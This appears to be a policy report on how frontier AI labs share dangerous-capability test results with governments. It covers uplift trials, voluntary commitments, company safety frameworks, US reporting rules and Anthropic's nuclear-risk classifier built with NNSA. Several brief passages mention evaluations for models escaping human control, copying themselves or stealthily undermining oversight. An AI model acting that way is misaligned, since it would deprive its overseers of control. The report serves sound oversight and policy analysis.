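# How Frontier AI Labs Share Dangerous-Capability Findings with Governments

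## What governments want to know and who can tell them

Frontier AI companies, or labs, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, build the most capable general-purpose AI models. Before releasing a new model, a lab usually tests whether it could help someone cause severe harm, for example by making a biological weapon or breaking into the computers that run a power grid, and whether it could escape human control. Governments want to know the results because they are responsible for public safety and can restrict a model, warn the people it endangers or prepare a defence. But the companies hold most of the information governments need.

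A lab has the model, the computing power to run it thousands of times and the records of its tests. The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety*, a guide for labs from October 2023, called this a "large information asymmetry", and it persists. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the evidence on AI risk, leading companies use more capable systems internally than they offer the public, and policymakers have limited access to information about how companies test for and monitor emerging risks. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) contrasts AI companies, which choose whether and when to disclose models they use internally, with drug companies, which must send the US regulator their trial protocols and results before and during testing.

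Governments' intelligence agencies have some idea which groups are seeking weapons and how far they have got, and their weapons scientists know which recipes work. Much of this is secret, so a lab's staff cannot check their model against it. Governments also have powers that companies lack, such as banning an export or sending in the police.

### What a test can and cannot establish

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model can do, or help someone do, something that could cause severe harm. Some evaluations do little more than give the model exam questions. Officials learn something closer to what they want to know from an uplift study, in which researchers give the same hazardous task to people with the model and people without it, and compare how often each group succeeds.

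Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, did this in a real laboratory. They recruited 153 people with minimal lab experience, most of them undergraduates, and gave them eight weeks to attempt five tasks that together resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence. They randomly assigned 76 people to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet plus the best models of mid-2025, without the filters that screen for dangerous requests. Four of the 77 people with the models (5.2%) completed the core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without them (6.6%).

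Too few people finished to tell whether the models helped. The success rate with the models was 0.79 times the rate without them, but with only nine finishers, the true ratio could plausibly be anywhere from 0.24 to 2.62. The models could have cut success by three quarters or more than doubled it. Other measurements on the same people suggest that the models may have helped. In growing cells, one of the five tasks, 68.8% succeeded with the models and 55.3% without, and more people in the model group reached 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked. Labs have also released much stronger models since.

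Even a careful trial leaves an official with much to interpret, and the choice of task matters as much as the sample size. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) found that novices with AI help were about four times as accurate on computer-based biology problems as those without it. Both findings can be right, since answering a question about a virus and keeping cells alive in a dish are different skills.

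The choice of participants also matters. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) suggests that someone with basic university training in biology may gain more than a novice, because they can ask sharper questions and judge the answers. *LLMs didn't help novices build viruses*, an essay responding to the laboratory trial, argues that help to experts matters more for the worst risks than help to novices, and will come sooner. Hong and colleagues found no sign that prior experience in biology changed how much the models helped with growing cells, but nearly all their participants were beginners, so this is weak evidence about experts.

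The choice of comparison group also limits what a trial can show. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a pre-launch trial in which ten people planned the reconstruction of a dangerous virus with a new model, Beam, and ten did so with an existing model, Kimi K3. This comparison is sensible for a lab deciding on a release, because what matters is whether Beam adds to the help that people can already get. But it doesn't support the report's conclusion that neither model gives novices material help, because nobody in the trial worked without a model. At best, the trial could show that the two models were about equally useful, and even that evidence is weak because each group had only ten people and one result was extreme.

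Someone also has to decide how much help is too much. In *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026), mostly Amazon researchers, tried to settle this for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons before looking at any results. They defined who counts as a non-expert, which for biology meant someone with at least one college course and no finished degree. They counted only attacks meant to cause 100 or more casualties, and used a search engine and other public tools as the baseline. Help was "material" only if it improved people's attack plans by a statistically significant and meaningful amount. By one measure, the model gave expert-level instructions across the weapon types. By the stricter test, it gave material help with radiological weapons only, so a minister could be given either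 of two accurate but very different findings from the same study.

Suppose a trial went perfectly and showed that a model raises a novice's chance of success at an attack from 5% to 10%. If ten people in a country would attempt the attack each year, the model adds one success every two years on average (10 × 0.05 = 0.5 a year). If one person would attempt it every twenty years, the model adds one success every four centuries. The trial measures the two success rates, but a government is far better placed than a lab to estimate how many people would attempt the attack and how likely police would be to stop them. This is the main reason a lab has to share its results with a government before anyone can say how large the risk is.

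### Three channels

Governments learn about dangerous capabilities in three ways: officials test the model themselves, the lab voluntarily shares its findings, or the law requires the lab to report them.

Access to the model gives officials the most independence, because they choose the questions and can include secret ones. How much they learn depends on the terms of access. The UK government guide recommends giving outside testers enough time, the ability to train the model further, and versions with the safeguards removed, since a thief or a clever user might remove them. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) distinguishes between model access, information about the model, and time allowed, and notes that outside testers often receive little technical information, which makes it hard for them to reach confident conclusions. Access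 also tends to come late. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (Clymer, Duan and colleagues, 2025) found that the US and UK testing institutes assessed models only before public release and had no mechanism for assessing models that a lab was using internally.

Disclosing test results takes fewer resources than giving governments direct access to a model, and it can start earlier. GovAI's *Proposing a Foundation Model Information-Sharing Regime for the UK*, an early plan for a voluntary scheme, proposed that labs share test results before and throughout training, then give direct access to the model shortly before release. The drawback of disclosure is that the lab can choose what to show. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) includes a quote that describes any review limited to what the developer chooses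 to show as "reviewing assertions with a stamp on them". An official who receives a summary cannot tell whether the lab tried hard to draw out the dangerous ability or stopped the first time the model refused.

When reporting is compulsory, the lab no longer decides whether to report, and a legislature can set deadlines and penalties. Governments still depend on the lab's own testing, and the lab has no duty to report an event or a model that falls just outside the legal definitions.

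The same kinds of information can pass through any of the channels. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) lists what developers could report. Combined with the UK guide and later work on internal use, the list covers six kinds of information.

| Kind of information | What it contains | What officials can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Test results | Scores from the lab's own tests and from outside testers | Judge whether a model calls for action |
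| Test methods | Who took part, what the comparison group had, how hard the testers pushed | Decide how far to trust a score, or repeat the test |
| Weaknesses in safeguards | Ways to make the model give help that it should refuse | Estimate what a determined user could get from it |
| Incidents | Harm that a model caused or nearly caused, break-ins, thefts of model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) | Warn others and look for patterns |
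| Internal use | Which unreleased models the staff use, and for what | See a danger before the public can reach it |
| Forecasts | Dangerous abilities that the lab expects from coming models | Prepare defences in advance |

Some of this information is hazardous in itself. The UK guide suggests that a lab might report a summary of its results but withhold the detailed techniques for drawing out a dangerous ability, because publishing them could help people who intend harm. But a government needs those techniques to check the results, so the guide suggests sending the full version to central government authorities and a less detailed one to everyone else. Kolt and colleagues propose a slightly different split, in which only governments would see the details of training, while test results, incidents and safeguards would also go to independent experts and to other labs that contribute their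 own reports.

Internal use is the newest item in the table. A lab may run a model for months before releasing it, and an employee with access could misuse it in that time. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) proposes uplift studies that compare the internal model with those already on the market. If the internal model adds almost nothing, a rogue employee gains little by using it. Because these studies take a long time, the paper suggests repeating them only after a significant advance. Clymer and colleagues worry that if AI systems start to accelerate AI research, dangerous abilities could appear inside a lab faster than governments can prepare for them. They want labs to tell their home governments quickly about any potentially catastrophic risk that emerges this way.

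### Why a lab might tell, and why it might not

Probably the most practical reason for a lab to share its findings is that only a government can supply someone with the security clearance needed to check whether a model has picked up weapons secrets. Reputation is another reason. According to *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, companies increasingly cite outside tests to persuade governments and others that a model is safe enough to release, and they use the results to improve their safeguards.

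Governments are also large customers that can take their business elsewhere. CPO Magazine reported that the US Department of Defense blacklisted Anthropic after the company refused to let the military use its models in autonomous weapons. That dispute had nothing to do with test results, but a lab that depends on government contracts has a reason to stay on good terms with officials. Labs also have to think about blame, because investigators would want to know after a disaster what the company knew and whom it told.

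Labs also have reasons not to share their findings with governments, and the first is delay. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that a company which holds back a model for more testing risks losing customers to a less cautious rival, and telling officials about an alarming result can lead to such a delay. Leaks are a second worry, since every official who learns of a weakness could expose it, and Kolt and colleagues warn that some recipients may lack the capacity to protect what they receive. In the same paper, which Kolt wrote while working at Google DeepMind, they list trade secrets, damage to reputation and legal liability among the obstacles. They suggest remedies for some of these. Labs could keep their training methods out of anything that competitors see, and legislators could create a safe harbour, meaning a rule that nobody may sue a company over what it reports in good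 faith.

The hardest objection to answer is that a lab that must hand over whatever it finds has a reason not to look very hard. Kolt and colleagues raise this possibility, but they also argue that a duty to report results would discourage labs from rushing ahead at the expense of safety. Nobody seems to have measured which effect is stronger. A safe harbour helps only partly, because a bad result can delay a release even if it never leads to a lawsuit. The natural fix is to require the tests as well as the results. But then someone has to define an adequate test, and the work of Gupta and colleagues gives an idea of how many choices that involves.

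### From Bletchley to the repeal of Executive Order 14110

Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, said in November 2023 that until then only the companies developing new AI models had tested their safety (Sunak (2023), in *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit*). He was speaking at a two-day summit at Bletchley Park, where ten countries and the European Union agreed with Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and other companies to work together on testing. China had signed the summit's general declaration on AI risks the day before but did not join the testing agreement.

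Two documents from the summit differ on how much the companies had agreed to. The chair's summary (UK government, 2023) refers to "state-led testing" of the next generation of models before release. The agreement itself, *Safety Testing* (UK government, 2023), is milder. In it, governments recognised "their increasing role" in seeing that outside evaluations happen, within each country's own laws, but no company undertook to hand over a particular model or to wait for a verdict. The summit's lasting result was two new government bodies. Britain launched what is now the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), and the United States set up the forerunner of its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

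The US government had meanwhile moved to make some reporting mandatory. On October 30, 2023, two days before the summit opened, President Biden signed *Executive Order 14110*. Section 4.2 directed the Secretary of Commerce to require regular reports from companies developing "dual-use foundation models", roughly, powerful general models that could pose a serious security risk. Companies had to report their training plans, who held the model weights and how they protected them, and the results of red-team tests, in which testers play the attacker. Until the government had written its own testing guidance, companies had to report the results of any tests they had run on biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, a model's use of software or tools to influence real or virtual events, or its ability to copy itself. This covered only tests a company "has conducted", so a company that had run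 none had no results to report during that period. The requirement initially applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, or more than 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences.

The order relied on the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law that lets the president demand information from industry "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise" to judge whether the country can supply its own defence. On January 26, 2024, the Commerce Department sent a mandatory survey to the companies it had identified. That September it proposed a permanent system in the Federal Register's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024). Companies would notify the department every quarter and answer follow-up questions within 30 days, and the Act's confidentiality protections would cover whatever they sent.

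Critics thought the statute could not support this use. A brief from the Mercatus Center argued that earlier presidents had used it for tangible shortages and production crises, and that Biden was turning it into a power to regulate AI. The department reasoned that the Act expressly allows studies of the industrial base, that the armed forces increasingly build AI into their equipment, and that the government must therefore know how reliable and secure the models are. The department seems to have had the stronger argument on collecting information, since the Act explicitly lets the president require reports. Using those reports to control releases would have been much harder to justify.

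The argument soon became moot. President Trump rescinded the order on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. The department had not finalized its rule by then. The White House's *2025 AI Action Plan* later explained that the order had "foreshadowed an onerous regulatory regime".

The arrangements in place at the end of 2026 are a patchwork, and ten cases cover most of them. Labs have promised in their safety policies to inform governments, and Anthropic has worked with the US National Nuclear Security Administration on what nuclear weapons information its models can provide. CAISI and UK AISI test models before release. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview raised the question of who should be told first about flaws in widely used software, and in June 2026 the Commerce Department placed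 export controls on two of Anthropic's models. The US government also reviews some models before release under an unpublished framework. California requires reports of critical safety incidents, and members of Congress have proposed federal duties. The EU AI Act provides for reports and inspections, and Chinese developers report to their government under China's own rules.

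## The companies' own promises to inform governments

In July 2023, leading AI companies first promised to share what they learn about dangerous capabilities, as part of eight voluntary commitments on AI safety announced by the White House. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI signed that month, eight more companies followed in September, and Apple joined in July 2024. In the second commitment, they agreed to work toward sharing information with each other and with governments about "dangerous or emergent capabilities", other safety risks and attempts to get around safeguards.

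The phrase "work toward" gave the companies wide discretion, and the commitment set no deadline and no level of danger at which they had to report a finding. Its most concrete part was to set up or join a forum for sharing information, which a company could do without telling any government about a particular model. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports that the companies intended to keep to the commitments until regulations on the same issues took effect. The commitments remained in effect after the repeal of Biden's executive order.

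In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They included xAI, which had not signed the White House commitments. Each company agreed to publish a frontier safety framework, its own policy on which capabilities trigger which precautions. The companies also agreed to tell the public how they were implementing their frameworks, and to give trusted parties, including their home governments "as appropriate", details too sensitive to publish. This went further than the White House text because it meant that home governments should learn more than the public. But each company decided what was appropriate, so a government has to read the individual frameworks to see what it can expect.

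### What the frameworks promise

Google comes closest to a direct promise. Its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) defines "critical capability levels", at which a model could pose a heightened risk of severe harm without precautions. If a model reaches one of these levels and poses "an unmitigated and material risk to overall public safety", Google aims to share relevant information with the appropriate authorities where this will make frontier AI safer. That information "may include" the model's characteristics, the test design and results, and Google's plans for reducing the risk. Google says it may also consider confidentiality and its own proprietary information.

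The word "unmitigated" narrows this promise considerably. Suppose Google's testers find that a new model could help a small group make a nerve agent, and the company then adds filters that it judges good enough. The model has still reached the critical level, but Google now considers the risk mitigated, so the promise doesn't apply. Officials would probably want to know anyway, because someone who obtains the model weights may be able to remove the safeguards, as Google warns in the framework.

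The current edition, version 3.1 from April 2026, also added a lower tier of "tracked capability levels". One of them covers a model that is stealthy and aware enough of its situation that Google cannot rule out it "significantly undermining human control". Google's promise to inform governments covers only the critical levels, so a model that reached this lower level would not trigger it. The promise has changed little since February 2025, when Google DeepMind (2025) already said it would "aim to share" information about an unmitigated risk. Rijo (2026), in *Google raises security to level 2+ for 3 types of dangerous AI*, reported that version 3.1 was still the newest edition in late September.

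Anthropic's promise is more firmly worded but narrower. Version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) contains no general promise to tell a government when a model crosses a danger threshold. Its closest commitment covers models that could replace the few experts able to develop new chemical or biological weapons. For these models, Anthropic "will" identify the most worrying routes to an attack, write recommendations for detecting and responding to them, and share these with "policymakers". This would help a government prepare, but Anthropic could keep the promise without sharing any test results.

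Anthropic relies mostly on publication. It promises a public Risk Report every three to six months, covering its tests, its safeguards and its reasons for going ahead. It also promises a separate analysis within 30 days of finding that a model used internally could pose much greater risks than those it has already analysed, either from the model acting against its developers' intentions or from automated research. The company may black out trade secrets or details that could help someone cause harm. At least 200 employees and, in some cases, outside reviewers receive the full report, but the policy doesn't mention governments as recipients.

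Anthropic introduced the Risk Reports in February 2026, when it completely rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP). GovAI explains in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the company had previously committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate precautions in place in time. The new policy separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic argues that if careful companies pause alone, the least careful ones set the pace. Officials now have more to read but fewer fixed commitments against which to check the company's decisions.

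OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, explains how the company complies with California's AI law and the EU Code of Practice. After a safety incident, OpenAI checks whether any law requires a report and whether other outreach is "advisable", including under its voluntary commitments. If the law requires a report, OpenAI says it will gather the information and send it to the authorities by the deadline. It also writes reports on the risks of its most capable models, as both sets of rules require. The document contains no broader promise to tell a government about an alarming test result.

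| Company | What triggers sharing | What the company shares | Wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | A critical capability that poses an unmitigated, material risk to public safety | Possibly model characteristics, test results and plans for reducing the risk | "aim to" |
| Anthropic | A model that could replace rare experts in developing new chemical or biological weapons | Likely routes to an attack and advice on detection and response | "will" |
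| OpenAI | An incident that the law requires it to report | Findings from its investigation | "will" |
| OpenAI | Any other incident where outreach seems "advisable" | Unspecified | No commitment |

OpenAI has a second policy, the Preparedness Framework, for the risks it considers most serious. In August 2026, the company went further in practice than the promises in the table. Its staff concluded on August 6 that they could not rule out "critical" hacking abilities in Astra, an unreleased model. OpenAI announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) and confirmed the rating on September 1 in *Path to Astra*. With the right tools, Astra could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

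So any official who read the company's website had a warning 25 days before the rating was final. But a public post cannot safely include the details officials would need to check the finding or protect a particular system. OpenAI was also rewriting the Preparedness Framework by mid-August, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026).

Meta, Microsoft and xAI also set capability thresholds, according to the comparison *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. Reaching a threshold is a natural time to alert a government, but setting one doesn't oblige a company to do so. Microsoft has since argued, in its policy paper *AI Safety Can't Wait* (December 2026), that voluntary action is not enough, and it calls for mandatory government testing of the most advanced models before release. This is a proposal for a law, so it does not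 yet bind anyone, including Microsoft.

Legal penalties may encourage companies to keep these promises but discourage them from making precise ones. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for violating the developer's own published framework, although Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) note in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* that it remains unclear what counts as a violation. A prosecutor could more easily check whether a company kept the promise "we will notify the government within 48 hours" than "we aim to share relevant information."

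### Scoring the promises

Two studies have tried to measure how well companies do on their commitments. Wang and colleagues looked at the behaviour of the 16 companies that had signed the White House commitments. They turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each based on the original wording, and looked for evidence in material the companies had published by December 31, 2024. Two researchers independently scored each of the 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on 363 (75.6%), and the whole team settled the rest.

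The average company met 53% of the indicators. OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%). Meta scored 67% and Apple came last with 13%.

The results on sharing information were much more uneven:

| Indicator | Companies that met it, out of 16 |
|---|---|
| Belongs to a forum or mechanism for sharing information | 16 |
| Shares information with other companies | 9 |
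| Belongs to a forum that shares information on risks | 7 |
| Shares information with government | 2 |

All 16 companies met the easiest indicator by belonging to a consortium run by the US AI Safety Institute, now CAISI. The researchers did not count this as sharing with government, because they found no evidence that companies gave the government non-public information through it. They also excluded sales to government, testimony to Congress and investigations by regulators. Only OpenAI and Anthropic received the point for sharing with government, because both had signed agreements that let the institute test their models.

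This indicator is odd to score from public documents, because a company had to share something non-public with the government and also publish evidence that it had done so. A company that briefed officials every month in secret would score zero. A public testing agreement would be enough to score one even if the testers had learned almost nothing, since it shows only that the institute was given access.

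Wang and colleagues acknowledge the first problem. They point out that only the commitment on public reporting, one of eight, included a promise to publish information, and that a company may not be free to reveal what it has told a government. They defend the method on the grounds that the companies made their promises publicly and say they support transparency. That's a reasonable basis for criticising a company's openness with the public, but we can learn little from it about what officials knew.

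If all 14 companies that scored zero for sharing with government had in fact briefed officials in confidence, correcting their scores would add 14 points out of 480 and raise the average from about 53% to 56%. This correction would barely change the general finding that companies fall well short of their commitments, but the share of companies informing the government would rise from 12.5% to 100%. The study therefore provides fairly good evidence that companies don't document what they do, but very weak evidence that they withhold information from governments.

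Wang and colleagues cite a 2024 MIT Technology Review article for which a journalist asked the first seven signatories what they had done, and six replied. The article found less evidence of progress on sharing information than on testing models or watermarking their output. This gives the pessimistic reading some support, but a company that keeps its briefings confidential would presumably not describe them to a journalist either.

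Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI scored the promises in 12 companies' frameworks against practices from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They used 65 weighted criteria on how a company identifies, analyses, reduces and governs risk. The governance criteria cover transparency, which includes sharing information with governments. Anthropic scored highest with 34%, Cohere lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that matched the best competitor on every criterion would have scored 54%, which means much of the shortfall came from companies not adopting practices that others in the industry had already promised.

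Governance had the widest gap between the median score, 20%, and the 75% that a combination of the best existing practices would have scored. The researchers also found that most companies used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major decisions, including whether to pause development. Google's promise to governments and the Seoul commitments have the same weakness.

Confidential briefings would not raise these scores either, but that is much less of a problem here, because Stelling and colleagues scored what the frameworks commit companies to do, and a secret briefing doesn't change a framework's text. A company may well do more than it has promised, but neither the public nor a government can hold it to something it never promised. The study is also limited because the researchers checked whether a commitment was present, not how good it was, and some of the scoring was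 a matter of judgment. Its scores do not describe the current documents, since it dates from December 2025, before Anthropic's rewrite, Google's version 3.1 and OpenAI's governance framework.

Companies could clear up much of the uncertainty without revealing anything dangerous. Wang and colleagues suggest that signatories publish a report six months after making a commitment, listing what they did to meet it. The report could give the date of each government briefing, the model discussed and the agency briefed, without disclosing what the company told the agency.

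## Nuclear weapons knowledge: Anthropic and the National Nuclear Security Administration

A company that has promised to share alarming findings often can't recognise them when they concern nuclear weapons, because the US government keeps secret the knowledge needed to judge a model's answers. Officials therefore have to help the lab make its model safer without revealing how to build a bomb, whereas in most of the ten cases the lab knows something that officials want to learn.

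The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) is the part of the US Department of Energy that maintains the country's nuclear weapons. It began testing Anthropic's Claude models in 2024 and later helped the company build a program that spots conversations about developing nuclear weapons.

### Secret from the moment of creation

Congress created a category called Restricted Data in the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 and kept it in the Act of 1954, according to *Security Classification of Information*, a history on the Federation of American Scientists website. The category includes the design of nuclear weapons. Zhang and Henderson explain in *AI "Born Secret"?* that Restricted Data is classified from the moment someone creates it, even if that person is a student with no access to secrets. Most government information, by contrast, stays open until an official classifies it.

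In 1979 a US court applied this rule to a magazine. The writer Howard Morland had figured out how a hydrogen bomb works from public sources and interviews. The government persuaded a judge to stop *The Progressive* from printing his article, arguing that the danger lay in combining ideas that nobody had published together before. The government dropped the case after similar material appeared elsewhere, so no higher court decided whether the rule was constitutional.

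A chatbot that combines scattered public facts into an answer does something similar to what Morland did. If an Anthropic employee without a security clearance asks Claude about a difficult step in designing a bomb and gets a confident reply, the employee can't tell whether it is correct. A government weapons designer could, but confirming it to the employee might reveal a secret. Anthropic therefore runs no nuclear or radiological tests of its own and relies on NNSA, according to its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6.

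The Atomic Energy Act also gives a lab a self-interested reason to want official testers. Zhang and Henderson see a high chance that a court would treat a model's bomb-making instructions as an illegal communication of Restricted Data, even if the model drew only on public sources. They add that a lab that has publicly warned about nuclear risks would struggle to claim it had no reason to expect harm. The Secretary of Energy could also subpoena a developer to examine a suspect model's outputs. Much of this is prediction, since no court seems to have applied the Act to an AI model.

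### From secret tests to a shareable list

Anthropic has given two starting dates for the partnership, February 2024 in the system card and April 2024 in an earlier post. Testing began that April with Claude 3 Sonnet, according to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024). NNSA's experts tried to get the model to help with nuclear weapons while it ran in a top secret computing environment. Anthropic believed this was the first use of a frontier model in such an environment. The pilot programme later moved to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and was due to run until February 2025.

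Anthropic took part voluntarily. In October 2024, President Biden issued a national security memorandum calling on the Energy Department and other agencies to test AI in classified settings, but by then NNSA had been testing Claude for six months.

According to the system card, NNSA gives Anthropic only "high-level metrics and guidance", so the company doesn't see the detailed evidence on what its own model can do. Anthropic doesn't publish the results.

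After a year of testing, Anthropic and NNSA began working on a defence. NNSA used its tests to write a list of risk indicators, which are signs that distinguish conversations about developing weapons from those about nuclear energy, medicine or policy. It wrote the list at a classification level that Anthropic's staff could read, so they could learn what to look for without learning how to build a weapon.

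Anthropic turned the list into a classifier, a program that sorts conversations as they happen, much as an email filter picks out spam. Testing it was awkward because NNSA had to protect its secrets and Anthropic had to protect its users' data. Anthropic therefore used example prompts from NNSA to generate hundreds of artificial ones, some concerning and some harmless. It ran these through the classifier and sent the results to NNSA, whose staff checked whether each prompt was labeled correctly. Anthropic then adjusted the classifier, and the two sides repeated the process.

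### How good is the classifier?

Anthropic announced the classifier in August 2025, reporting that it caught 94.8% of the concerning prompts in a test, flagged none of the harmless ones, and labeled 96.2% of all prompts correctly. The test used more than 300 prompts, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*.

About 73% of the test prompts must have been concerning, because the classifier's only mistakes were the 5.2% of concerning prompts that it missed, and these made up 3.8% of all prompts (3.8 ÷ 5.2). If there were 300 prompts, about 220 were concerning and about 80 were harmless.

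The classifier raised no false alarms in the test, but the test included only 80 harmless conversations, so its false-positive rate in use could still be a few percent. A classifier that wrongly flagged 1% of harmless conversations would have about a 45% chance of flagging none of 80 (0.99⁸⁰), and one that wrongly flagged 3.7% would have about a 5% chance.

A rate of that size would matter a great deal because real attempts to build a nuclear weapon are rare. Suppose Claude has a million conversations that touch on nuclear subjects, and 100 of them are real attempts to get help with a weapon. The classifier would catch about 95 of those, and the table shows how many false alarms it would also raise.

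| False-positive rate | False alarms | Real attempts caught | Share of flags that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 100 | 95 | 49% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 95 | 9% |
| 1% | 9,999 | 95 | 0.9% |
| 3.7% | 36,996 | 95 | 0.3% |

At a false-alarm rate of 1%, a reviewer would go through more than 100 flagged conversations for each real attempt. To be reasonably sure that the rate was as low as 0.01%, Anthropic would need to run about 30,000 harmless test prompts without a false alarm.

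The test is also limited because Anthropic generated the prompts from NNSA's examples. The results mostly show how well the classifier learned what NNSA wanted it to look for, and are much weaker evidence of whether it would catch requests worded in ways NNSA hadn't thought of.

Anthropic was already using the classifier on a portion of Claude's traffic when it announced the results. During a period of news about nuclear weapons in the Middle East, the classifier wrongly flagged some conversations that were only about current events. Anthropic corrected these errors with a second system that reviews several flagged conversations together and so has more context. The classifier also caught some deliberately dangerous prompts from Anthropic's own testers, who didn't know it was running. Anthropic gave no detection or false-alarm rates for real use, and it didn't say whether it would tell NNSA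 about a user who seemed to be trying to build a weapon.

Anthropic said it would share its approach with the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for frontier AI companies, so that other developers could build similar safeguards with NNSA. It is unclear how many have done so. The method does little for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run without the classifier. Zhang and Henderson consider these the most urgent case, because developers can't take back weights after releasing them. They also argue that private conversations with officials may work for a few large labs, but that smaller developers need a clear procedure for getting a model checked.

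### Why biology is harder to divide up

Much of the knowledge needed to make a biological weapon is in published research, and vaccine developers use the same techniques. A lab can therefore hire biologists and do much of the testing itself. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6 devotes about a dozen pages to biology and a single paragraph to nuclear and radiological risks. In one of the biology trials, participants with the model performed about twice as well as those without it, although experts did not broadly agree that any one plan was likely to succeed. The card gives no nuclear result for readers to assess.

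Los Alamos National Laboratory, one of NNSA's own weapons laboratories, had a different role in its work with OpenAI than NNSA had with Anthropic. In July 2024, OpenAI and Los Alamos announced that they would study whether GPT-4o, a model that can process images and speech, helped trained scientists and novices with standard laboratory tasks. These included growing cells, separating them in a centrifuge and putting foreign genetic material into an organism. Los Alamos was contributing laboratory work and expertise in biology, which OpenAI could in principle have found at a university.

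Copying the nuclear classifier for biology would also be difficult. A vaccine researcher and an attacker might use identical words to ask how to grow a virus. A list of warning signs would then either flag many legitimate scientists or let many attackers through. A classifier couldn't identify which of two identical questions was dangerous, even if it were built using secret intelligence about who is seeking biological weapons.

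### Nobody can check the whole arrangement

Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, who has a background in nuclear safety, describes Anthropic's promise as security theatre. She argues that a model is limited by its training data, so if Claude never had access to nuclear secrets, the classifier has nothing to protect.

The history of Restricted Data suggests that this goes too far. Neither Morland nor John Aristotle Phillips had secret documents. Phillips, a Princeton undergraduate, designed an atomic bomb on paper from public information in 1976, and the government classified his work. A model that reasons well enough might also work out a design from public information. But Khlaaf's point is a good reason not to read much into early tests. If the models of 2024 knew little about weapons, a reassuring result from them would be almost no evidence that a much more capable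 successor is safe.

A more basic problem is that outsiders can't check either side's claims, because they can't see NNSA's results, its indicators or the conversations that Anthropic flags. The partners can't fully check each other either. Anthropic has to trust that the indicators cover the right dangers, and NNSA has to rely on Anthropic to report how the classifier performs with real users, because it validated the classifier on artificial prompts.

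Keeping the questions and answers secret is justified because publishing them could help someone build a bomb, and because an agency with no product to sell is a better judge than the company alone. But those reasons don't justify keeping everything secret. NNSA could publish which models it tested and when, and whether its findings led Anthropic to change anything. Anthropic could publish how many conversations the classifier flags and how many of those turn out to be harmless. Neither disclosure would reveal anything about weapons design.

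### The dispute with the Pentagon

A dispute with the Pentagon put Anthropic's partnership with the NNSA in doubt in 2026. Anthropic had refused to allow the use of Claude for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. On February 27, President Trump ordered most federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately and gave the Pentagon six months to phase it out, according to PBS. On March 3, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth formally determined that using Claude in the Pentagon's systems was a "significant supply chain risk". Three days later, the Pentagon ordered its staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

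Because NNSA is part of the Energy Department, Trump's order threatened the partnership more directly than the Pentagon's label did. Axios' *These federal agencies may have a Claude problem now* (2026) reported that Claude was then available across Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, another of NNSA's weapons laboratories. An NNSA spokesperson said the Energy Department was reviewing all its contracts with Anthropic and all its uses of the company's technology (Salem, *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA*, 2026).

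Neither NNSA nor Anthropic seems to have said publicly since then whether the testing continued. An order to stop using Claude could easily stop the testing too, because the testers have to run the model. The dispute did cut off parts of the National Security Agency from Anthropic's Mythos 5 in June, as DiMolfetta reported in *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access amid Anthropic supply chain dispute* (2026).

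Anthropic challenged the Pentagon's "supply chain risk" designations in two courts, with opposite results. In March, a federal judge in California temporarily blocked one designation, calling it "contrary to law and arbitrary and capricious", as Semafor reported. The California court ruled for the company again in August, according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026). On September 25, a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a separate designation made under another law, finding "ample support" for the Pentagon's view that Claude posed a national security risk. *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the company was weighing its options.

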